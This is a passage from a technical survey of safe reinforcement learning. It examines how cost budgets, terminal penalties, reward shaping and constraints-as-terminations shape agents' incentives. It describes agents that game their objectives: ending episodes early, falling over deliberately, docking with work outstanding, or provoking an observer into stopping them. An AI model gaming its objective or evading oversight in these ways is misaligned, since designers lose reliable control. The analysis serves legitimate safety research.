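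Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that replacing the long-run average with a discounted total isn't safe either. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs no cost for 300 steps and then a cost of 1 on every step after that has a discounted total of only about 4.9.

**Cost per delivery.** Under this rule the robot gains nothing by docking early, because it also makes fewer deliveries. The software has to count deliveries so that the robot cannot inflate the total, for instance by picking up a parcel and putting it down again. The ratio is undefined for an episode without deliveries, but the designer can avoid the division by requiring E[total cost − 1.25 × deliveries] ≤ 0. A robot that docks at the start satisfies that version but earns no reward. The rule also allows more harm as deliveries increase, so a robot that makes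 100 deliveries may incur a cost of 125.

**The remaining budget as part of the state.** An ordinary policy chooses its actions without knowing how much of the budget it has already spent. Sootla and colleagues add the unspent budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step it becomes

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs, which they set to 1 in their experiments. Once z is negative, the agent incurs a large fixed penalty n on every step. The aim is to keep each individual episode within budget, and not just the average. On a pendulum task, where Lagrangian methods had some episodes over the limit, all the evaluation episodes of the modified algorithms stayed within it. When the researchers removed z from the state in the double pendulum task but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse.

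This method lets the robot hurry until the budget is gone and then drive carefully, which was worth 400 in the example. The robot can also use it to find exactly when to end the episode, and an episode that ends after 250 steps with z = 0 fully satisfies the rule. A robot that has exceeded its budget has an even stronger reason to end the episode. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 for the double pendulum. With that value, a delivery robot that went over budget with 750 steps left would be penalized 150,000 for staying and nothing for falling over, unless the designer had added a penalty for falling.

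Knowing the remaining budget does not guarantee better learning. Sun and colleagues tried adding both the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state on a car navigation task with a budget of 50. The agent did worse on both reward and cost than one trained with a budget of zero, whose episodes ended at the first unsafe step. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes varying the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the agent is still learning. That changes when the budget runs out, but no further costs are counted once an episode ends early.

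The designer can charge a departing robot for the cost it would have incurred by staying. At step 250, with 750 steps left at 0.1 each, the charge is 75. Added to the 25 already incurred, this brings the total to 100, so leaving no longer helps the robot meet the budget. The designer also has to decide which exits to charge. Charging every exit penalizes a robot that finishes its round at step 250 and has no reason to stay. If docking is exempt, a robot can avoid the charge by docking with parcels still on board, unless the exemption requires a finished round.

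The robot can also manipulate the projection. If the projection uses recent cost per step, the robot can reduce the charge by driving carefully for a short while before leaving. Using the cost critic's prediction from just before the exit avoids this problem. But as the robot learns to leave, the critic learns to predict low costs in the states that lead to the exit, and the charge shrinks. To prevent that, the critic would have to learn from episodes in which the exit was unavailable.

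If the running total of cost carries over between episodes, the robot starts each episode with any amount by which it has already exceeded its budget. The allowance must grow with the number of steps rather than the number of episodes. If each new episode adds another 25, four short episodes add 100, and the robot can keep hurrying by ending episodes early.

Yu and colleagues developed a method of this kind for tasks that never reset. Their algorithm divides time into planning periods, which they call episodes, and carries the accumulated violation z from each period into the next. It changes the reward on each step to

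r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero when the agent is within its limit, then rises, first quadratically and later in a straight line. Any step that increases an outstanding violation therefore incurs an immediate penalty, and reducing the violation earns the penalty back. Over the whole run these terms add up to −Φ(final z), however many periods the run contains, so the agent gains nothing from the end of a period.

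The new algorithm's total violation after T steps provably grows, with high probability, roughly in proportion to √T, so the violation per step shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes a finite number of states, known costs, and an environment in which the agent can always get back to the states that matter. A robot that falls over and cannot get up breaks the last assumption. In an experiment on a small artificial task of 32,000 steps, the violations of two of the older algorithms grew in direct proportion to time, while the new algorithm's grew more slowly.

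If unused budget carries over between episodes, the cost of any single episode is no longer guaranteed to stay low. A robot that has driven carefully for a week could use up the accumulated budget by driving recklessly for one afternoon. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) makes this objection to constraints that span many episodes, giving the example of a robot that should complete every attempt at walking without damage. A designer could combine a per-step allowance that carries over with a separate cap on each episode's cost.

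### How benchmarks end episodes and report costs

Whether the loophole can appear in published results depends on the test tasks. In the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the episode continues after each success, and the software moves the goal to a new random location whenever the robot reaches it (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In its velocity tasks, walking and hopping robots earn more reward by moving faster but incur costs for speeding. Eckel and colleagues used two of the navigation tasks and one velocity task, SafetyHopperVelocity, which was the only one of the three that allowed episodes to end early.

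The *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* page in the documentation for MetaDrive, a driving simulator, lists seven ways for an episode to end, including arrival, leaving the road, several kinds of crash and a step limit. In the version meant for safety research, crashes into vehicles and objects don't end the episode, partly because frequent endings would make training too hard. An agent therefore can't avoid the cost of later crashes by crashing early. But in the general code, leaving the road always ends the episode, with a cost of 1 and a reward of −5.

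If the safety version keeps that rule, the road's edge is an exit with a fixed price. Suppose the car expects to earn a further reward R and incur a further cost C if it stays on the road. Under a Lagrangian penalty, driving off scores better when

λ(C − 1) > R + 5.

With R = 100 and C = 5, that happens once λ exceeds 26.25. A method that only reduces cost would lead the agent to drive off whenever C exceeded 1.

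*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a design in which a short episode has no such advantage. Episodes end on success, at a safety violation or at a timeout, and a violation has a cost of 1. Since the first violation ends the episode, the agent has no later costs to escape, and the expected total cost is close to the probability of a violation. Discounting weakens this design somewhat, because at γ = 0.99 a violation at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total.

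Benchmarks usually report the trained policy's average return and average total cost per episode. Eckel and colleagues note that Safety Gym also reports a cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, but this covers all of training and not the finished policy. A total per episode can be hard to interpret without the episode's length. In the SafetyHopperVelocity results from *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, a basic policy-gradient method has an average cost of about 882, and TRPO has an average of about 448. We cannot tell from these totals alone whether TRPO's hopper moved more slowly or fell sooner. In the same library's results, some algorithms have a cost of exactly 25.00 because the software stops their episodes when the cost passes the limit, so those agents used their entire budget.

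### Figures that would reveal the exploit

Four additional figures would distinguish an agent that behaves safely from one that leaves early. These are their values for the three policies in the delivery example:

| | Hurries throughout | Hurries, docks at step 250 | Drives carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1,000 | 250 | 200 |
| Total cost per episode | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Episode length | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
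| Cause of exit | Timeout | Docked, work outstanding | Timeout |
| Cost per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total cost with docking disabled | 100 | 100 | 0 |

MetaDrive already records the episode length, the cost of each step and separate flags for arrival, crashes, leaving the road and reaching the step limit, so researchers who use it could report the first three with little extra work. They should calculate cost per step by dividing the total cost of all episodes by the total number of steps, because averaging each episode's rate would give a ten-step episode as much weight as a 1,000-step one.

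The last row requires a further test, in which the trained policy runs with the exit disabled. This test works well when the exit is a dock, because the robot can keep driving. It is less informative when the episode ends in a fall. A hopper lying on the floor is no longer speeding, so its cost may stay low even with termination disabled, and its policy has not been trained to act from that position.

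The SafetyHopperVelocity results of Eckel and colleagues come closest to a measured case. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with three random seeds and a cost limit of 25. In the first third of training, the Lagrangian algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower total cost per episode than SAC-LB, which uses a different kind of penalty, but its episodes were also much shorter. Eckel and colleagues call such totals "deceptively low" and suggest that agents might learn to terminate early. To correct for length, they divide the longest run of unsafe steps in an episode by the episode's length, then average the worst cases. TRPO-Lag scored 0.85 on this measure and SAC-LB 0.76, so they conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely in the first third of training.

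The comparison favours SAC-LB for a reason unrelated to safety. The measure takes the worst episode in each batch of experience, and TRPO-Lag collected ten episodes per batch while SAC-LB collected one. Even if both agents behaved identically, the worst of ten episodes would usually be worse than a single episode. Over all of training, TRPO-Lag had a much lower cost per step than SAC-LB (0.17 against 0.73). It finished with an average total cost of 15.1, within the limit, while SAC-LB finished at 369.

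These results show that short episodes can make an agent's total cost look better than its behaviour. They don't show that any agent learned to fall because of the budget, since hoppers often fall early in training with or without one. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate this effect, so the argument that budgets lead agents to end episodes early remains analytical. Researchers could test it directly by training the same hopper with and without the cost constraint and comparing how often it falls at equal levels of skill. They could also hold λ at several fixed values. If the constraint is causing the falls, falls should become more frequent as λ rises, even in hoppers that have already learned to stay upright.

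## Penalties for unsafe terminal states: how large they must be

A designer who worries that the delivery robot will fall over to escape later costs can attach a penalty to falling. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a penalty can be too small, using a four-state task called the chain-walk. The agent starts one step away from an unsafe state and, by another route, two steps away from the goal. Every step has a reward of −1, and reaching either place ends the episode. Walking to the goal therefore has a return of −2 and stepping into the unsafe state has a return of −1, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. If the designer replaces the reward for entering that state with a penalty, the agent still prefers it until the penalty is worse than −2.

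The −2 comes from the length of the safe route, not from harm done in the unsafe state. If the goal were 20 steps away, the penalty would have to be worse than −20. To choose the penalty, a designer therefore has to know what the agent would gain by falling.

### Ending the episode when the budget runs out

One way to use such a penalty is to end the episode as soon as the agent breaks its safety constraint. Sun and colleagues turn a task with a cost budget d into an ordinary task without one. They add the running total of cost, b, to the state. The task is unchanged while b is at most d, but once b exceeds d, the agent enters the absorbing state and receives a termination reward r_e. They prove that, if r_e is low enough, the best policy in the new task is the best policy that stays within budget in the original.

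In the proof, a policy that stays within the budget never triggers the new rule, so its return is the same in both tasks. A policy that breaks the budget gets the reward it had collected by then plus r_e, so the designer can lower r_e until every such policy scores worse than the best compliant one.

The proof doesn't give a value for r_e, but a sufficient one can be calculated from the range of rewards. Over an episode of N steps, a policy that breaks the budget collects at most N × r_max, where r_max is the highest reward per step, and one that complies collects at least N × r_min, where r_min is the lowest. Any r_e below N(r_min − r_max) is therefore enough. For 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, that is any value below −1,000.

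A much smaller penalty may be enough. Suppose that hurrying costs the delivery robot exactly 0.1 per step. The robot can earn at most 400 within its budget of 25, by hurrying for 250 steps and driving carefully for 750. If it breaks the budget, it can earn at most 400.8, by saving the 251st hurried step for the very end. A termination reward below −0.8 removes that advantage. Breaking the budget any earlier would also forfeit the reward from the rest of the episode, and that loss provides most of the deterrent.

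The equivalence holds in deterministic environments, where a constraint on the average cost is the same as a constraint on the cost of each episode. When costs are partly random, a budget on the average allows some episodes to exceed it, while the new task ends every episode that does.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a maze 16 units wide, where the agent starts in the centre and has 32 steps to reach a target without touching lava. The target pays 30 for every step spent there, and every other step costs 0.1. An agent that never finds the target loses at most 3.2, so a termination reward of zero would make the lava a slightly better place to be. They set r_e to −10. These are the numbers of successes in ten attempts:

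| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard learning algorithm | 2 | 2 |
| CPO, a constrained algorithm | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 3 | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 10 | 8 |

The results in the table can't be attributed to the termination rule alone. When every unsafe step ends the episode, the agent sees little beyond the area around its starting point, so Sun and colleagues also gave it a recurrent network that summarises its last few steps and helps it generalise to unfamiliar states. The rule did matter on three walking and hopping tasks, where TD3 learned to move forward only with early termination, whether or not it had the recurrent network.

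For tasks with a budget above zero, they mostly used a stricter version that ends the episode at the first unsafe step. They explain that this version must fail when the agent starts inside a closed ring of unsafe ground and the target lies outside. A budget of 1 allows the agent to cross the ring once, but if its episodes end at the ring, it never learns how to behave beyond it.

### Charging for a failure forever

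*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives an explicit formula for how large the per-step penalty C must be for the best policy never to choose an unsafe action. Unsafe states are absorbing and yield a reward of −C on every step, so with discount factor γ their value is −C/(1 − γ).

The difficulty is that an agent can be doomed before it has failed. A car that is going too fast to stop in front of a pedestrian hasn't hit anybody yet, and may go on collecting reward until it does. Thomas and colleagues call such states irrecoverable, and assume that any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H is the time it takes to brake to a halt. Their condition is

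C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

To prove it, they compare the best that an unsafe action could bring with the worst that a safe one could.

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and then −C forever. This is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. At worst it earns r_min on every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ).
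3. The safe action is certain to score better if the first value is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives r_max − γᴴ(r_max + C) < r_min, and solving for C gives the condition.

Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, which makes γᴴ about 0.904. The table gives the smallest C for three ranges of reward, and the single penalty that has the same value as a penalty of C repeated forever.

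| Rewards between | C must exceed, H = 10 | Single payment, H = 10 | Single payment, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.106 | −10.6 | −173 |
| −1 and 0 | 1.106 | −110.6 | −273 |
| −1 and 1 | 1.211 | −121.1 | −446 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the doomed agent can collect at most 9.56 before it fails. A penalty of 10.57 imposed ten steps later has a discounted value of 9.56 at the moment of choice, which cancels that gain, so any larger penalty deters the agent. Subtracting 1 from every reward raises the required penalty by exactly 100, because it lowers the value of continuing forever by 1/(1 − γ). A designer who adds a small penalty per step to hurry the robot, without changing the penalty for falling, may therefore make falling worthwhile again.

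H has a large effect because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. At H = 500, with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty would have to be about −15,000. The formula is practical for failures that quickly follow a mistake, such as falls and collisions, but much less practical for delayed failures, such as a battery running flat an hour after a wrong turn.

The formula also assumes a deterministic environment. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action is safe if its risk of ever leading to failure is below some level p, and riskier actions lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. One of their conditions on C divides by qγᴴ − p, but they also note that q can't exceed p, which makes that quantity negative. The inequality they started from then has no solution when C and r_max are zero or more. This is because an action with a risk just under p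 is almost as dangerous as one with a risk just over it, and if the riskier action earns more, no fixed penalty can reliably separate them.

Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and practises in it for ten steps at a time, so the agent can meet many of its failures in simulation. After each episode it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They proved a guarantee only for a cautious version that uses the worst of several predictions. The version they tested averages the predictions instead, because assuming the worst seemed to discourage exploration.

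They tested it on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. Episodes ended when the robot fell or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright, which would have discouraged falling even without the penalty. The algorithm earned similar or better returns than four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of the violations. Those methods had no learned model to train in, so comparing the algorithm with a version whose penalty C is set to 0 is a fairer test of the penalty. That version learned about as fast but violated the safety condition more often.

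### When the safer choice can also fail

With chance involved, both actions may lead to the unsafe state, only with different probabilities. Suppose that a careful policy fails with probability q₁ and earns G₁ apart from any penalty, while a risky one fails with a higher probability q₂ and earns G₂. The careful policy scores better when the size of the penalty exceeds

(G₂ − G₁)/(q₂ − q₁).

Suppose the risky route earns 5 more than the safer one, which fails in 10 per cent of episodes. A penalty of just over 10 is enough if the risky route fails in 60 per cent of episodes, but the penalty has to exceed 500 if it fails in 11 per cent.

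Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace both parts of this fraction with properties of the environment, so that one penalty works for every pair of policies. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to end an episode, from any starting state. It limits how much more one policy can earn than another. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, where for each pair of policies they take the state in which the difference is greatest. Read literally, this makes controllability zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so such pairs have to be left out. They call the result the Minmax penalty, and apart from a rule that it is never milder than the lowest reward, it is

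(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability.

The chain-walk illustrates the formula. In its random version, each action has the other action's effect with probability p, and an agent one step from the goal stays where it is with probability p. The penalty actually needed equals the expected cost of the safe route, which is one step to the middle state plus an average of 1/(1 − p) steps to the goal.

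| p | Penalty needed | Diameter | Controllability | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −2.33 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 0.4 | −2.67 | 2 | 0.2 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −11 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 |

At p = 0.5 the two actions do the same thing, so no penalty can make the agent safer. At other values of p, the formula gives a large enough penalty, but it needs both the diameter and the controllability. At p = 0.9, using the diameter alone would give a penalty of −10 and using the controllability alone would give −1.25, both of which are too mild.

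The 2023 paper's main theorem goes further, stating that the formula is exact, so that any milder penalty leaves the agent with an unsafe policy. The chain-walk contradicts this, since at p = 0.25 a penalty of −3 already makes the safe route better. A 2024 poster on the same method by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues replaces the exact value with a lower and an upper bound on the smallest sufficient penalty. It adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

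### Letting the agent estimate its own penalty

To calculate the diameter and the controllability, a designer would need to know how every policy behaves from every state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a shortcut. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and its lowest and highest estimates of any state's value. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, the software replaces the reward with the lowest estimate minus the highest, or with the lowest recorded reward if that is worse. For example, if the estimates range from −3 to 8, the agent receives −11 for entering an unsafe state, provided it has never received a lower reward.

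This treats the controllability as 1, but the penalty partly corrects itself. When the agent fails by accident, the penalty lowers the agent's value estimates for the states that led to the failure, which widens the range of estimates and raises the next penalty. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and in the worst state the agent fails with probability f whatever it does and otherwise earns nothing. The penalty P then settles where P = 1 + fP, or P = 1/(1 − f), which is 2 for f = 0.5 and 10 for f = 0.9. If f = 1, as when a robot is already toppling, the equation has no solution, and in principle the penalty could keep growing as long as the agent's estimates keep adjusting to it.

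In a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's own a quarter of the time, the learned penalty balanced failures and training time well. With no random actions, a fairly small learned penalty was enough to keep the agent out of the lava. As random actions became more frequent, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes, although it still failed more often because it started next to the lava.

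Nangue Tasse and colleagues also ran a harder test, using a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. They changed the task so that hitting a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, with and without the learned penalty. They also trained two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero, and used ten random seeds for each method. The three methods without the learned penalty earned high returns over short episodes that often ended in a collision. Adding the penalty to TRPO greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

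The colliding robots probably took risks because driving fast through the hazards brought more reward than driving around them, and a penalty of −1 was too small to change that. They weren't necessarily trying to end their episodes, because the task rewarded them for moving toward the goal, and a collision meant losing future reward as well as receiving the penalty. A larger penalty makes a collision less attractive whatever the agent's reason for risking it.

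The latest version of the work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), makes the shortcut its main method. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values, and the designer has no new settings to tune.

### What an oversized penalty costs

If the penalty is too small, the agent can still benefit from ending the episode early, but all three groups found that larger penalties have drawbacks. In the lava grid world, larger penalties made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand instead of calculating it, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward. Sun and colleagues found that lower termination rewards, which amount to larger penalties, produced more conservative policies, with less cost and slightly less reward. Outside the maze,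 they used an r_e of only −1.

The size of a penalty determines how much extra reward an agent should require before taking a risk. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000, the delivery robot should take a shortcut that adds 1 percentage point to its risk of falling only if the shortcut adds more than 10 to its reward. At a penalty of 100,000, the shortcut would have to add more than 1,000. No shortcut is likely to add that much, so the robot may be more careful than the designer wanted.

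The effect is worse early in training, when the robot falls often. With a penalty of 1,000, a robot that falls on half its attempts to leave the room loses an average of 500 per attempt, so standing still looks much better. It then gets little of the practice that would reduce its falls. A huge penalty also doesn't guarantee safety, as Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent showed.

Using one penalty for all failures also treats them as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and that their agents become very risk-averse. They suggest giving minor failures a fraction of the full penalty. An agent would then pass closer to the vase, but if the full penalty was only just large enough, a fraction of it no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the vase however much reward it gives up.

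### Shaping rewards at the end of an episode

A designer may undo a terminal penalty by accident with reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. The standard form gives each state s a potential Φ(s), for instance a number that rises as the robot gets closer to its dock, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted return these additions cancel each other, since each potential is added on one step and subtracted on the next. What remains after an episode of T steps is

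γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best. The other term depends on where and when the episode ends. If the terminal state has a potential other than zero, the shaping rewards make some exits more rewarding than others.

Suppose the potential is 100 minus the distance to the dock in metres, and γ = 0.99. A robot that falls 10 metres from the dock after 20 steps keeps 0.818 × 90, or about 74. One that docks after 100 steps keeps 0.366 × 100, or about 37. A penalty of 30 for falling is about 25 after discounting, so counting only these terms, the robot that fell still scores about 12 more.

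Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state solves the problem. The last shaping reward before a fall is then −Φ(s), which cancels what the robot gained by approaching the dock. The dock's potential must also be zero, even though a designer will naturally want to make it the highest. Any reward for docking should be part of the task's own reward.

A terminal penalty is in effect a shaping reward that deliberately breaks this rule. If every ordinary state has a potential of zero and a fall has a potential of −P, shaping adds −γP to the reward on the step when the robot falls and nothing on any other step. The penalty changes the best policy because the terminal potential isn't zero.

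### When an observer ends the episode

Sometimes a person decides when an episode ends. A passenger who dislikes how a car drives may tolerate one sharp turn and take over after the fifth. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination Markov decision process. An observer privately assigns a cost to each thing the agent does and adds these costs up. On each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

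1/(1 + e^−(total cost − b)),

where b measures the observer's patience. At b = 5, the probability is 0.7 per cent per step for an agent with no accumulated cost, 12 per cent at a total of 3, and 50 per cent at a total of 5. Costs may be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes. The agent never sees the costs and learns only whether the episode has ended.

After the observer steps in, the agent receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. Rewards in the theoretical model lie between 0 and 1, so being stopped is never better than continuing, and the agent has a reason to please the observer without any added penalty. If rewards could be negative, the incentive could reverse. For example, a delivery robot that expected to lose 0.5 per step would gain by annoying people until somebody switched it off.

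The proposed algorithm, TermPG, estimates the hidden costs from the moments when observers did and didn't intervene. It then discounts future rewards by the estimated probability that the episode will still be running. Tennenholtz and colleagues compared this with a fixed penalty for being terminated, using a driving game and four small arcade games. In one version of the driving game the observer objected to collecting coins. In the other, a model trained on 512 interventions by five people decided when to stop. The average returns, not counting the penalties, were as follows:

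| Task | Standard method | Standard, with penalty | TermPG | TermPG, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Driving, human stops | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The penalty raised the standard method's average on four of the six tasks, but raised TermPG's on only one. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between the five random seeds. Still, on every task, TermPG without a penalty beat the standard method with a penalty. A fixed penalty marks the ending as bad, but the agent must also learn which of its earlier actions caused it.

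Tennenholtz and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the estimated accumulated cost from TermPG's reward on every step. This raised the return from 8.3 to 11.8 in the driving game with human stops, but lowered it from 8.2 to 2.3 in Breakout. An incentive to quit could explain some of the drop in Breakout, though they didn't test this. An agent with a large accumulated cost may face a negative reward on every remaining step, which it could avoid by ending the episode early.

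### Recent alternatives to a fixed penalty

A penalty affects behavior only through the agent's estimate of where failures happen. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer failures to learn from. Its estimate of which states are safe then gets worse, which eventually makes the policy less safe again. The paper studies constrained learning, but the same thing could happen to a robot with a well-chosen terminal penalty, because once the robot rarely falls, it gets little new evidence about what leads to a fall.

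A safety filter removes the need to choose a penalty size because it intervenes before the agent fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends training and deploying an agent with the most permissive filter available, one that interferes as little as safety allows. On tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. Such a filter prevents the agent from ending an episode unsafely, whereas a penalty only discourages it from doing so. This works only if someone can build a filter that recognises irrecoverable states in time.

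Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, use a large penalty that the environment never imposes. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their theoretical agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to −L, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted value falls below a threshold. Unlike with a terminal penalty, the designer doesn't have to list the unsafe states in advance. The drawback is that the agent is cautious about new plans in general, including harmless ones.

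### The exits that carry no penalty

A terminal penalty applies only to the endings the designer has labelled unsafe. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, Thomas and colleagues' formula requires a penalty of about −453 for falling in the crowded corridors, where the delivery robot's rewards are 1 or −4 and average −0.5 per step. The robot will no longer fall over deliberately, but it will dock with its parcels undelivered, because docking is still worth 0 and working forever is worth −50.

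A larger penalty for falling makes every exit that carries no penalty more attractive, and it can even make the robot dock when the work is worth doing. Suppose the remaining deliveries are worth 40 and the robot has a 5 per cent chance of falling while it makes them. At a penalty of 500, the expected loss from falling is 25, so the robot carries on. At a penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 50, so the robot scores better by docking at once.

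A penalty for docking or for taking a stop action has to depend on whether work is outstanding, so the software must track that work until the episode ends.

A penalty for reaching the time limit has a different problem. If no other exit is available, every policy reaches step 1,000 and receives the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. If the robot can leave sooner, the penalty gives it another reason to leave early.

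## Constraints enforced by termination on legged robots

A terminal penalty discourages an agent from ending an episode. Several robotics groups instead use termination to discourage robots from breaking safety limits. When a robot breaks a limit, the learning algorithm cuts off some of its future reward, so the robot learns to respect the limit. This works only if the expected future reward is positive. If it is negative, the cut-off reduces the robot's losses, and breaking the limit becomes another way to escape them.

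Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) developed Constraints as Terminations (*CaT*) for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Its motors should not exert more than 3 newton metres of torque. The robot also has to stay within limits on the speed and acceleration of every joint and the force of every footfall, and it must not hit anything with its knees or body. Further constraints set its walking style, such as keeping its body level on flat ground. There are more than 60 constraints in all, and a designer who wrote them into the reward as penalties would have to choose a weight for each.

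### How a violation becomes a loss of reward

At each step, CaT turns the robot's violations into a single probability, δ (delta), that the robot loses all its reward from that step on. Suppose one joint exerts a torque of 3.6 newton metres.

1. The software measures how far the joint is over the limit. Here the violation c is 0.6. A joint within its limit has a violation of zero.
2. It divides the violation by a running maximum M, which tracks the worst recent violation of the same constraint. If M is 2.4, the result is 0.25. Anything above 1 counts as 1.
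3. It multiplies the result by P, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for this constraint. With P = 0.25, the joint's termination probability is 0.0625.
4. It does the same for every other constraint and takes the largest probability as δ.

In one formula, where i runs over the constraints,

δ = maxᵢ Pᵢ × clip(cᵢ / Mᵢ, 0, 1).

After each batch of training data, the running maximum moves part of the way toward the worst violation in that batch:

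M ← τM + (1 − τ) × (worst violation in the batch),

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. As the robots improve, M shrinks, so an excess of 0.6 that once gave a small δ later gives a large one. The division also puts torques, speeds and forces on a common scale.

The learning algorithm is PPO with two changes. In each round of training, it

- collects experience from the simulated robots as usual;
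- computes δ for every step;
- multiplies every reward by 1 − δ;
- replaces the marker for the end of an episode, normally 0 or 1, with δ;
- updates the policy as usual.

The paper states in one sentence that the rewards are multiplied by δ, which would give the robot reward only for steps on which it broke a constraint. This is a slip, since the algorithm listing and the stated objective both use 1 − δ.

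With these changes, the value that the algorithm assigns to a step is

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′)),

where r is the reward for the step and V(s′) is the continuation value of the next state. The algorithm doesn't draw a random number to decide whether the episode ends. It scales the reward down by the probability, which gives the same result on average.

The termination applies only in the calculation of value, so the software does not reset the simulated robot. A robot that exceeds its torque limit keeps walking, and its later steps enter the training data like any others. It can therefore still learn which actions bring it back within the limit.

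For most constraints, which Chane-Sane and colleagues call soft, P rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore early and comes under more pressure to comply later. For collisions and heavy footfalls, which they call hard constraints, P is 1. A robot lying on its body then gets a value of zero on every step, whatever it does, until the contact ends.

### Why negative rewards reverse the incentive

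Multiplying a robot's expected return by 1 − δ moves it toward zero, which is a loss if the return is positive and a gain if it is negative. The table shows the value of a step for two robots whose expected returns from that step on are 40 and −40.

| δ | Robot expecting +40 | Robot expecting −40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −40 |
| 0.05 | 38 | −38 |
| 0.25 | 30 | −30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A violation with δ = 0.25 lowers one robot's expected return by 10 and raises the other's by 10. For the robot whose expected future return is negative, the best action is to break a hard constraint, because that removes all of that future return.

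The effect grows if the robot violates a constraint on every step, because each step multiplies the remaining rewards by another 1 − δ. A robot that earns 0.5 per step forever has a value of 50 at γ = 0.99, and constant violation at δ = 0.25 cuts this to about 1.5. With a reward of −0.5 per step, constant violation raises the value from −50 to about −1.5. In that case, the running maximum M could lead to even larger violations, because M rises as the robots in a batch violate more, and a robot then needs a larger violation to reach the same δ.

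Chane-Sane and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are never negative. They say this loses no generality because it covers any reward with a lower bound, presumably because a designer can add a constant to make the reward non-negative. But the size of the constant affects what the robot learns. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises a continuation value from −40 to 60, so a violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the expected return by 15. Adding 2 raises the continuation value to 160, and the same violation lowers the expected return by 40. The constant therefore has the same effect as the size of a terminal penalty, and the designer has to choose it as carefully.

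Even with positive rewards, a robot can gain from a violation that brings enough extra reward at once. Suppose that a robot can earn 1 on this step without a violation and that its discounted future reward is 40. A violation with δ = 0.25 must earn about 14.7 on the same step to break even. If the future reward is only 5, the violation needs to earn only 3. The deterrent is therefore weakest when the robot has little future reward left to lose, such as when it has begun to topple.

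### A bonus for surviving

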